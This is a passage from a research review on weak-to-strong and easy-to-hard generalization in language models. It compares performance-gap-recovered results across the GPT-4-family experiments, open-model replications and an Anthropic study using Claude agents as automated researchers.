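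A more serious problem is that when a model starts with a very low score, its gain can reflect how badly it followed instructions before training. The two Qwen models had no instruction tuning, and an untuned model can know an answer without stating it in the required form. The 7B model scored 16.9% on the Minerva quantitative problems, while the instruction-tuned version scored 41.5%. EasyRL brought the untuned model to 43.4%, which accounts for a large part of its average gain. On the GPQA science questions, the effect of size was reversed, with a gain of 17.9 points at 1.5B and 6.5 at 7B. The 1.5B model had started at 1.5% on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%, so it was evidently not giving usable answers.

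### When the hardest problems teach the most

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached a conclusion that seems to be the opposite of the others. They studied which problems to train on when the budget covers only a tenth of those available. Each model attempted every GSM8K training problem five times before training, and they ranked the problems by its success rate. They then trained the model with GRPO on the easiest, hardest, middle or a random tenth, and tested it on ordinary held-out problems. The table gives the gain over the untrained model in percentage points. The last column is the gain from the easiest problems divided by that from the hardest.

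| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth | Absolute gap | Easy gain / hard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 30.7 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 31.2 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 22.4 | 0.40 |

The ratio in the last column is calculated like an SGR, but it isn't one, because the test covers problems of every difficulty. It doubles from the smaller Qwen3 model to the larger one, while the absolute gap stays about the same. On a second task, which requires tracking objects as people swap them and had only 125 test problems, the ratio rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the absolute gap also widens, from 12.8 to 19.2 points. Neither result shows easy training falling further behind in relative terms as the model grows.

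Pikus and colleagues explain their result by counting how often a group of attempts had mixed scores during training. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this happened in 3.7% of training steps with the easiest problems and 34.1% with the hardest. The model already solved the easy problems nearly every time, so it learned nothing from most of those steps. Llama-3.1-8B started from a much lower accuracy and got mixed scores on 20.9% of steps even with the easiest problems. It gained almost as much from them as from the hardest.

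The same mechanism therefore explains failures at both extremes. Level 5 of MATH is too hard for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the easiest tenth of GSM8K is too easy for Qwen3-4B. Even the hardest problems in GSM8K are grade-school word problems, and a model that failed all five attempts before training could evidently begin to solve some of them within 1,000 steps. Qwen3-4B solved 409 of 1,000 problems less than a quarter of the time, which is surprisingly poor for a 2025 model on grade-school problems. Some of those failures may have come from a strict rule for extracting the final answer rather than from wrong arithmetic.

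People can label these problems easily, as they can the rolling-ball question, so the advice to spend a labeling budget on problems that a model fails is consistent with relying on easy supervision.

In the only test on much harder problems, Pikus and colleagues gave the trained versions of Qwen3-4B the 15 problems of a 2025 AIME contest, with eight attempts at each. The untrained model, the model trained on the easiest problems and the model trained on random problems each solved five, and the model trained on the hardest problems solved six. This comparison does have a floor, an easy-trained score and a hard-trained score on the same hard test. It gives an SGR of 0, but that value depends on one of the 15 problems.

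If how much a model learns depends on its success rate on the training problems, a larger model should learn less from a fixed easy set, because it already solves more of it, and more from a fixed hard set, because it now solves some of it. The recovered share would then be above 1 or impossible to calculate for small models, and would fall below 1 as models grow. The MATH results for Qwen2.5 at 1.5B and 3B fit the first part of this pattern. The Qwen3 results don't fit the later fall, since the share rose from 4B to 14B, and the rough figures from EasyRL are flat. Each of these comparisons has only two sizes from one family. A better test would train at least three sizes on the same easy and hard problems and record how often each model solved them before training.

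## GPT-4-family models trained on a weaker model's labels

Most of the comparisons so far cover a tenfold range of model size or less. Burns and colleagues covered seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, or about a 3,000-fold range in parameters by EleutherAI's rule of thumb. They used base models, which had learned only to predict text, and all of them shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. This avoids the differences between model families, which blurred the effect of size in several smaller studies. The series doesn't include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" here means a small model in the series at about GPT-2's level.

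The main experiments use weak labels on problems of every difficulty, so they don't measure easy-to-hard generalization. An appendix to the paper reports three easy-to-hard experiments with correct labels.

### How the weak labels reach the student

The largest set of experiments uses 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and review sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned all of them into yes/no tasks. For example, they split each multiple-choice question into one item per answer option, and the model predicts whether that option is correct. They balanced the two classes, so guessing scores 50%. They followed the same procedure for each dataset and each pair of model sizes.

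1. Split the training items in half, keeping items that share a question or passage together.
2. Fine-tune a small model on the first half with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
3. Have the supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as a 0.7 chance that an answer is correct.
4. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those labels.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels to get the ceiling.

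The researchers then scored all three models against the true answers on separate test items and calculated the PGR, the share of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling's score that the student closes. They kept GPT-4 itself and about half of the language datasets out of the experiments while developing their methods, so they did not tune the methods to the largest student.

The chess experiments follow the same steps, with 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for testing. Each model reads the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and writes the next move. The supervisor labels each puzzle with the move it assigns the highest probability.

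The last experiments train the models as reward models for ChatGPT. Each item has a conversation and two possible replies, and the model predicts which reply a human labeler preferred. The reward models in the mathematics studies instead judged whether a solution was right. The data are private to OpenAI.

### Three different trends with student size

Burns and colleagues plotted the size trends without tabulating the values, so the PGRs below are approximate. All come from plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

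| Setting | PGR as the student grows, same supervisor | Typical PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median of 22) | Rises | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Falls | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs close in size |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Stays low | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

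On chess, with the smallest supervisors, adding compute to the student raises its accuracy with true labels but hardly changes its accuracy with weak labels, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) falls. On reward modeling, the plotted accuracies lie between about 60% and 72%, so a student that recovers 10% of the gap beats its supervisor by at most about one point. In all three settings, a larger supervisor gives a better student, and on chess it also raises PGR substantially.

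The best-known result comes from the language datasets. Burns and colleagues state in their introduction that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises it, and nearly 80% with an added training term called the confidence loss. Later, they report that the added term raises median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. They don't explain why the two starting figures differ. The GPT-2-level supervisor may be a size above the smallest one, or "about half" may loosely summarize several pairs. The 25% figure is safer for the widest gap because it refers to one defined pair, and an appendix gives a similar average of around 20%.

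As with SGR, PGR can rise without the student getting closer to its ceiling in accuracy points, because the ceiling also rises with student size. If the supervisor scores 60, a student with a ceiling of 80 and a PGR of 25% scores 65, and a larger student with a ceiling of 90 and a PGR of 50% scores 75. Both are 15 points below their ceilings.

PGR can also rise because the student was already good at the task before training on weak labels. On seven of the language datasets, Burns and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy was poor at most model sizes and much better for the largest models. For the largest students, putting five weakly labeled examples in the prompt also worked about as well as fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels, and sometimes better. Five examples give little information about a task, so the largest models must already have had most of the ability they needed. Part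 of the upward trend in PGR is therefore probably due to larger students performing better before training on weak labels.

Zero-shot accuracy on chess also rises with model size, because the models saw many games in pretraining, all from players rated 1800 or higher. But PGR on chess falls with size. A ratio like SGR, which is measured from the student's zero-shot accuracy, would be negative for the students that training on weak labels pushed below that accuracy.

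The importance of the extreme pairs depends on the gap that developers expect to face. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, suggests in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that the first target is models less than four orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond human level. He calls the number a rough educated guess. If he is right, pairs whose supervisor is a few orders of magnitude below the student matter more than the GPT-2-to-GPT-4 pair. On chess, weak labels work best for these closer pairs.

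### Students that had never seen labels

GPT-4's pretraining text probably included discussions of questions much like those in the language datasets, along with their answers. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage and warn that it may make the results look too good. They tested for it with image classification. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 model, and the students were linear probes on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels.

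| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with true labels | Gap to ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 3.0 | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 10.7 | 42% |

AlexNet scored 56.6%, so both students clearly beat it on a task for which they had never seen a ground-truth label. The more capable student beat it by more, but recovered a smaller share of the possible gain and ended more than three times as far from its ceiling. Two students with different designs aren't enough to establish a trend with size, but the direction matches the chess result, and label leakage cannot have inflated the scores in this experiment.

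### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues point out, plain fine-tuning should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of 0. To see why it doesn't happen here, it helps to separate the items the supervisor gets right from those it gets wrong. On a yes/no task,

student accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the supervisor's accuracy, *r* is how often the student agrees with it when it is right, and *c* is how often the student copies it when it is wrong. Take a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a student that agrees with 90% of its correct answers. If the student also copies 70% of the errors, it scores 72%. If it copies only 40% of them, it scores 81%.

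Burns and colleagues found that *c* falls as students grow. Larger students agree less with their supervisor, especially on items the supervisor gets wrong, even though they have more capacity to fit its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data.

On chess, agreement between student and supervisor also falls as the student gets larger, but the lower agreement doesn't help. One reason may be that chess isn't a yes/no task, though Burns and colleagues didn't test this. On a balanced yes/no item, a student that rejects a wrong label is automatically right. A chess position may offer thirty legal moves, so a student that rejects its supervisor's bad move can easily choose another bad one. This can't explain the result for reward modeling, which is a choice between two replies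 and still had the lowest PGR.

Students learn their supervisor's errors if training goes on long enough. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires the true labels, so the method isn't usable in practice. The main language results come from runs that stopped when agreement with the weak labels on a separate set was highest, which gets about a third of that benefit. The chess and reward-modeling runs had no early stopping.

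How well a student generalizes depends on how easily it can copy its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested this by replacing those errors with artificial ones at the same error rate. Students generalized well when the labels were flipped at random, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the errors followed a simple pattern, such as always mislabeling the longest items, students quickly learned to copy them. In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. This made copying trivial, and the average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

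This last result makes it doubtful that the language trend holds for much larger models. A model pretrained on a vast amount of human writing may predict human mistakes very well, and larger models may predict them better. But small language models' mistakes hardly appear in GPT-4's pretraining data, so the falling *c* could be specific to this setup.

### The confidence loss

The confidence loss makes it cheaper for the student to disagree with its supervisor. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student's target on each item is the supervisor's probability. Burns and colleagues mixed that target with the student's own prediction:

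target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

The weight α sets how much the student's own predictions count in training. It starts at 0, rises steadily over the first 20% of training, and then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The gradual increase presumably lets the student learn the task before its own predictions have much influence. The cutoff for rounding these predictions is set for each batch so that exactly half of them become 1, which matches the balanced classes.

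Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.4 chance of being correct, and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the cutoff and rounds to 1. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student's estimate toward 0.4. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its answer. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.7, so the student becomes somewhat less confident.

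On the language datasets, the loss helped most when the student was far larger than its supervisor. With it, the largest students recovered nearly the whole gap on many datasets, even with the smallest supervisors. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than without it, which makes sense because it reinforces the student's own predictions, and a small student is often wrong. The loss also failed to help, or did harm, when student and supervisor were close in size and on datasets where accuracy falls with size even with true labels. The largest students also had a larger α, so the curves don't show the effect of size at a fixed α.

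With the confidence loss, students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and stopping training at the ideal moment raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 without the loss. In a few of the best cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it had trained on. A later theoretical paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), reaches a compatible result, suggesting that a student trained with the usual cross-entropy objective is more likely to beat its supervisor when its predictions are more decisive.

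The method's balancing step needs a task with few possible answers and a known mix of them, so it doesn't carry over to writing a chess move or a proof. In a summary for OpenAI's website, Burns and colleagues state that the loss also doesn't work on the ChatGPT preference data. They write there that the resulting GPT-4 student performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the language tasks, while the paper's abstract has "close to GPT-3.5-level performance". By either description, the best result in the study was a model with GPT-4's pretraining performing like an earlier generation.

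### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

On chess, weak labels worked across small gaps in size and failed across large ones. Bootstrapping therefore splits one large gap into several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for an even larger one, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step.

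Bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had flattened under direct supervision. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language datasets and none on reward modeling. The researchers expected this because PGR in those two settings didn't fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so training a chain of models in small steps had less room to help. The final student still depends on the errors of every earlier model in the chain. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Burns and colleagues leave open whether repeated training on model-written labels degrades the models.

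Neither method helped reward modeling. PGR did rise, by roughly 10 to 20 points, when the student first trained on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences, and then on the weak labels. The gain held even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. Combined with stopping at the ideal moment, this step brought PGR to about 30% to 40%. The researchers suggest that a base model doesn't readily represent what makes a good assistant reply, and that training on many replies helps it do so. But some of those replies came from people or stronger models, so part of the gain may come from better examples than a weak supervisor could have supplied.

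### Correct labels on easy problems only

In the appendix, Burns and colleagues use correct labels but restrict which problems the models train on. Their main experiment of this kind uses a subset of the language datasets. They rate each problem's difficulty by the smallest model that answers it correctly, provided every larger model does too.

They chose a difficulty cutoff, kept only the training items at or below it, and trained a model on those items with true labels. Because a low cutoff leaves fewer items than a high one, they reduced every training set to the number available at the easiest level. They used the same unfiltered test set for every run. Only the difficulty of the training items changed along a curve, and they drew such curves for models across the size range.

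Accuracy generally rose with the difficulty cutoff, so training on only the easiest items lowered accuracy, even with perfect labels. But smaller models' accuracy rose only up to a point and then fell, generally once the items became too hard for the model to fit. Large models trained on easy items often performed well.

The small models' decline in supervised training resembles that of Qwen2.5 1.5B in reinforcement learning on the hardest MATH problems. The items here are yes/no questions with no worked solution, so a model that can't work out why an answer is correct can learn only noise from the label. Some of the hardest items may also have wrong labels, since the full training set includes items that no model gets consistently right. So training on items of all difficulties does not give a true ceiling on small models' performance.

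For large models, the finding is encouraging but hard to convert into a recovered share. The curves have no zero-shot baseline, and the test set mixes easy and hard items, so a model could do much worse on the hard ones and still perform well overall. The definition of difficulty guarantees that the largest models already answer every easy item correctly when they train on other data. Pikus and colleagues would predict little learning from such items in reinforcement learning, but the good results suggest that in supervised training these items still work as a cue for the task.

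### Easy chess puzzles and hard ones

In the chess version, Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300, and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or above. Each run used 50,000 training puzzles, except at the lowest cutoff, where there were too few and they used 25,000. One easy puzzle, rated 695, is solved by a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate on the next move.

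Ratings make it possible to put a number on the train-test distance. By the standard Elo formula, a player's chance of solving a puzzle is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((puzzle rating − player rating) / 400))

A player rated 800 would solve a 2000-rated puzzle about one time in a thousand, and a player rated 1300 about one time in 57. This is a much larger jump in difficulty than the one from high school to college questions in the Llama-2 comparison.

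Averaged over all test puzzles, the easy-trained models did well and beat their zero-shot scores, even when the training puzzles were rated 800 or below. The benefit often extended past the training range, to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, before it disappeared. On the hard puzzles, the easy-trained models scored about the same as zero-shot or slightly worse. The SGR is therefore close to 0 or slightly negative, provided that training on puzzles of all ratings improved the hard-puzzle score. Burns and colleagues plot results for several model sizes, but they describe one general pattern and no trend with size.

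This matches the pattern in the grids from Kordi and colleagues, with gains near the training level and losses far from it. It is also consistent with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw as the distance between training and test questions grew. The average score would have hidden the failure, as it did for the long GSM8k problems.

In a last experiment, the researchers used GPT-4's difficulty ratings for the language datasets to train students on the easiest 30% or 50% of items with true labels. Accuracy rose more steeply with student size than it did with weak labels. This is the only result in the appendix that compares the two kinds of supervision by size. The researchers call it preliminary and say noisy ratings may explain it. If GPT-4 misjudged which items were easy, the "easy" set also contained hard items, which made the students' task easier than intended. This is a serious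 possibility because GPT-4's ratings agreed only weakly with other difficulty measures on some language tasks.

### How weak labels differ from easy data

Both designs rely on the student's pretraining to make up for missing or unreliable information about hard problems. Easy data have correct labels but include no hard problems, while weak labels are often wrong on the hard problems they cover. Training on easy data is a case of covariate shift, which means the questions change between training and test but the rule linking questions to answers stays the same. With weak labels, the questions stay the same, but some of the training labels reproduce the supervisor's errors.

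Adding weak labels affects the student differently from adding easy data. With unlimited weak labels, the student would eventually learn to imitate its supervisor, including its errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large-scale experiments in which adding teacher-labeled examples first helped and then eliminated the student's advantage. Easy data contains no errors to imitate. More of it makes the student better at easy problems, but its answers to hard ones depend on how it happens to generalize.

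In one experiment, Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor was usually more accurate when it was more confident, so the remaining labels were mostly correct and mostly on items that a weak model finds easy. The filter helped only when the weak labels were very inaccurate, at around 60% correct, and it stopped helping once they reached 70% to 80%. At that point, the benefit to the student of training on the hard items apparently about equaled the harm from their wrong labels.

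*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers an explanation for why mislabeled hard items could be useful. In its model, a problem can contain an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both, and the weak supervisor can detect only easy patterns. When a problem contains both, the supervisor uses the easy pattern to label it correctly, and the student, which can detect both, learns to connect the hard pattern with the right answer. The student can then solve problems that contain only the hard pattern, where its supervisor is close to guessing. If too few training problems contain both patterns, the student struggles to learn the hard one. By the same reasoning, a training set of purely easy problems would teach the student nothing about the hard pattern, however many correct labels it had.

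Real human supervision would contain mistakes and would cover only questions that people can answer. Leike describes the goal as training a model on such supervision so that it will tell the truth on difficult questions that people can't answer. The main experiments test the effect of the mistakes but not the move to harder questions, because the student's training and test problems come from the same datasets and have the same spread of difficulty.

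The trend with size doesn't transfer from one design to the other either. On the language datasets, larger students gained partly because they copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. That source of improvement disappears when all the labels are correct. So the rising PGR is weak evidence that the share recovered from easy data would also rise, and the falling PGR on chess is equally weak evidence that it would fall.

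## Weak-to-strong tests on open and production models since 2024

Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on language tasks and fell on chess, but only OpenAI can train the models they used. Other researchers have since run weak-to-strong experiments on open models, and Anthropic has tried one method on a production model. Whether the trend reappears depends on what each experiment holds fixed.

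The student's size, the supervisor's size, and the ratio of the first to the second all matter, but no experiment can change just one of them. Enlarging only the student raises the ratio, enlarging only the supervisor lowers it, and keeping it constant while one model grows means enlarging the other too. Enlarging the student under a fixed supervisor comes closest to human supervision, because people's abilities stay roughly the same while models improve.

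### The basic effect in open models

EleutherAI tested a single pair, Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters supervising Llama 3 with 8 billion, so its study varied none of the three quantities, but it shows that the basic effect exists outside OpenAI's models. EleutherAI used 25 language datasets, most of which Burns and colleagues had also used. On four of these, supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect, which left nothing to recover. PGR was above 0 on each of the other 21. EleutherAI published the values for individual datasets only as charts. It calculated them from ROC AUC, the chance that a model scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so they are not directly comparable with a PGR based on accuracy.

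None of EleutherAI's attempts to improve on plain training helped consistently. The confidence loss came closest, beating plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets. Chance alone would produce 16 or more wins only about 1.3% of the time, but EleutherAI's two statistical tests, which also take the size of the differences into account, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. The confidence loss presumably did much worse than plain training on a few of the other five datasets. The researchers also had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, which brought no consistent gain. Using probes on the student's activations to replace or drop suspicious labels did worse than plain training.

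EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. It adds that this may not hold for larger models, since Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped mainly when the student was far larger than its supervisor.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a similar setup, pairing each of four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, for 12 pairs. It measures how similar the two models in each pair are before training, to see whether similarity predicts the student's gain. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and end up at 75% if the two know different things. The students are too close in size to show how the gain changes with scale.

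### Larger students under the same supervisor

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) varied the student and supervisor separately, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The supervisors were small models already trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each supervisor wrote one solution to every training problem from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, and the student learned to imitate these solutions through SFT. The paper's measure is the same as PGR, except that the ceiling is the student's own score after GRPO with correct answers. The table gives the measure's average over four mathematics tests and the GPQA science questions.

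| Student | Supervisor | PGR, all solutions | PGR, only solutions with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1.5B | 47% | 71% |
| 14B | 7B | 53% | 66% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 50% | 69% |
| 32B | 7B | 81% | 94% |
| 32B | 14B | 135% | 175% |

With the 1.5B supervisor, the recovered share stayed at about half when the student's size more than doubled. It also barely changed when the researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers, a filter that needs an answer key and so goes beyond weak supervision. A 7B student recovered more, but it was a version of Qwen specialized in mathematics, so it doesn't belong in the same size comparison.

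PGR can be positive even when training makes the student worse. The 7B student scored 60.2% on MATH500 before training and 52.0% after learning from a 0.5B supervisor that scored 32.2%. The ceiling was 80.2%, so its PGR is 41%, but its SGR is −41%.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed*, moved the experiment into pretraining and found a decline with student size on one measure. They trained models of 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 and 8.0 billion parameters and paired every size as student with every size as teacher. This kind of training is called distillation. The student learns to predict the actual next token of a text and also to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token:

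loss = (1 − α) × error on the real text + α × mismatch with the teacher

The student therefore always trains on correct data, and the teacher's signal is added to it. Lu and Liu compared each student with the same model pretrained in the ordinary way, so PGR cannot be calculated. A positive result means the teacher helped beyond what correct data alone provides. They tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 and reported the best result for each measure. Because α was never 0, a teacher that adds nothing useful produces a negative result.

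They measured perplexity on held-out text from the same source as the training data (in-domain) and on 11 other collections. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. They also averaged accuracy over 15 benchmarks. The table shows how the 0.7B teacher affected students of each size, with all models trained on 50 billion tokens. Positive numbers are improvements over ordinary pretraining, as a percentage of its score.

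| Student taught by a 0.7B model | In-domain perplexity | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | +0.1% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B | −0.3% | +1.6% | +0.7% |
| 3.8B | −1.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| 8.0B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |

The in-domain loss grows steadily with student size. A likely reason is that the 0.7B teacher has an in-domain perplexity of 14.9, while an 8B model reaches 9.0 without help, so matching the teacher makes the larger student worse. Benchmark accuracy also declines, but a relative change of 0.3% at this level is only slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. Gains on other text show no trend. Neither study reproduces the rise that Burns and colleagues saw on language tasks, although both depart from their design, one by training on written solutions and the other by using the teacher alongside correct data.

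### Larger supervisors for the same student

The open-model results agree better with one another and with the GPT-4 family's results when the student's size is fixed, because a larger supervisor then usually produces a better student. Lu and Liu found this pattern on every measure for their 8B student.

| Teacher of the 8.0B student | In-domain perplexity | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
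|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | −3.2% | +1.4% | −0.3% |
| 1.7B | −1.9% | +3.4% | +0.6% |
| 3.8B | −0.6% | +4.8% | +1.8% |
| 8.0B | +0.8% | +7.1% | +3.1% |

All three smaller teachers made the 8B student worse on in-domain text but better on other text, and two of them raised its benchmark accuracy. Lu and Liu conclude that distillation improves generalization more easily than fit to the training distribution. They chose the best α after seeing the results, which probably inflates the noisier accuracy figures a little, but they report the same findings with a single α for all measures.

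In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the 32B student's PGR rises from 50% to 81% and then 135% as its supervisor grows from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rise is plausible, but its size is unreliable because the supervisor's score gets close to the ceiling. The 14B supervisor scored 80.6% on MATH500, and the published ratio implies a ceiling only 1.6 points higher, a difference of eight problems.

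For the 14B student with a 7B supervisor, the average PGR over the five tests is 53%, but only because of the AMC contest. Of its 40 problems, the supervisor solved 26, the ceiling model 24 and the student 23. The student came last, but its PGR is 150% because both differences in the formula are negative. Averaging the raw scores first gives 49.9 for the student, 50.5 for the supervisor and 54.7 for the ceiling, which makes the PGR about −14%. For the same student with the 1.5B supervisor, both ways of averaging give just under 50%, because the ceiling is about 24 points above the supervisor.

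A larger supervisor may help because it is a better supervisor or because it is closer in size to the student. Lu and Liu's results suggest that quality explains at least part of the benefit. They kept the teacher at 0.7B and the student at 1.7B, and varied how much text the teacher was trained on. A teacher trained on 10 billion tokens made the student 2.9% worse on in-domain text and 3.2% worse on other text. A teacher trained on 300 billion tokens made it 0.9% better on in-domain text and 4.4% better on other text. But quality doesn't explain everything, because a teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, raised benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while the more capable 8B teacher raised it by only 2.8%.

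### Closer pairs and larger pairs

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026, first appeared October 2025) reports two trends with model size on a task closer to ordinary use, writing good replies to users' requests. It measures win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge model (GPT-4) picks the student's reply over a fixed reference model's. The scores below average four win rates from two prompt sets, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

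The method, ConG, requires two versions of the weak model, one from before and one from after training on preferences between replies. As the weak model generates replies, ConG favours words that this training made more likely, which filters out some of the habits the model already had. The strong model is first trained to imitate these replies and then to prefer them to its own.

| Supervisor and student | Student before training | Plain weak training | Confidence loss | ConG |
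|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B to Llama3-8B | 26.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 23.4 | 25.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B to Llama3-8B | 26.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 42.8 |

Plain training on replies from the weak model without preference training made the students much worse than they were before, and the confidence loss hardly helped. With replies from the preference-trained version, plain training left the students about where they had started. ConG added 15 to 18 points in all four pairs. The rankings held when GPT-5 replaced the judge and when people rated a tenth of the comparisons. The study has no ceiling, so a recovered share can't be calculated, and a ten-point gain from a base of 26 may not mean the same as one from a base of 35.

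These four pairs are nearly identical in size. The size trends come from other pairs, whose scores the study plots but does not tabulate. A 7B student gained more from a 7B supervisor than from a 1.5B one, which the researchers attribute to the smaller capability gap. With the student's size fixed, this is another case of a larger supervisor giving a better result.

Second, the gain was larger from 3B to 7B than from 1.5B to 3B, which the researchers attribute to the larger student making better use of the weak model's signals. But the supervisor was also twice as large. The student is about twice the size of its supervisor in both pairs (2.3 and 2 times), so this comparison shows what happens when both models grow. Comparing 1.5B to 3B with 1.5B to 7B would isolate the effect of the student's size. The charts include both pairs, but the researchers don't discuss that comparison.

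Lu and Liu's grid allows a similar check on three pairs in which the student is a little over twice the teacher's size: 0.7B teaching 1.7B, 1.7B teaching 3.8B, and 3.8B teaching 8.0B. As the pairs get larger, the gain on other text rises from 1.6% to 2.7% to 4.8%. In-domain text shows small losses of 0.3% to 0.6%, and the gain in benchmark accuracy goes from 0.7% to 0.1% to 1.8%. Larger pairs therefore did steadily better on one of the three measures, in line with the contrastive study. A gain that requires a larger supervisor is of limited use when the supervisor is a person, who can't be scaled up.

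### From small models to production models

Wen and colleagues tested whether a method tuned on small models still works at production size. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, running as research agents, spent 800 hours in total looking for ways to train Qwen3-4B on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The best method reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two researchers had tuned for seven days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports PGRs of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for that method. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

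The method they moved to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was a different one, with a PGR of 0.78 on the small pair. (In the summary, Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the 0.78 one.) It asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on items of each kind, and combines the two sources:

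P(reply A is better, given the weak label) ∝ P(weak label, if A is better) × student's own estimate for A

Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.8, and the supervisor chooses B on a kind of item where it is right 60% of the time. A gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and B gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.73. The student trains on these corrected labels, and its new predictions replace its old estimates for another round.

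If the student has no preference (0.5), the corrected label is the supervisor's, 0.6 for B. Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4. The best configuration improved its score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise, and Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw those preferences out because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B, without letting the model reason first.

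This is one attempt with one method, and the student's size, the dataset and the training infrastructure all changed together. Wen and colleagues report no PGR for it, so it can't be used to extend a trend across model sizes. They warn that methods may not transfer between small and large models. Methods based on reinforcement learning or in-context learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on larger ones, and a method that relies on a large model's zero-shot ability might fail on a small one.

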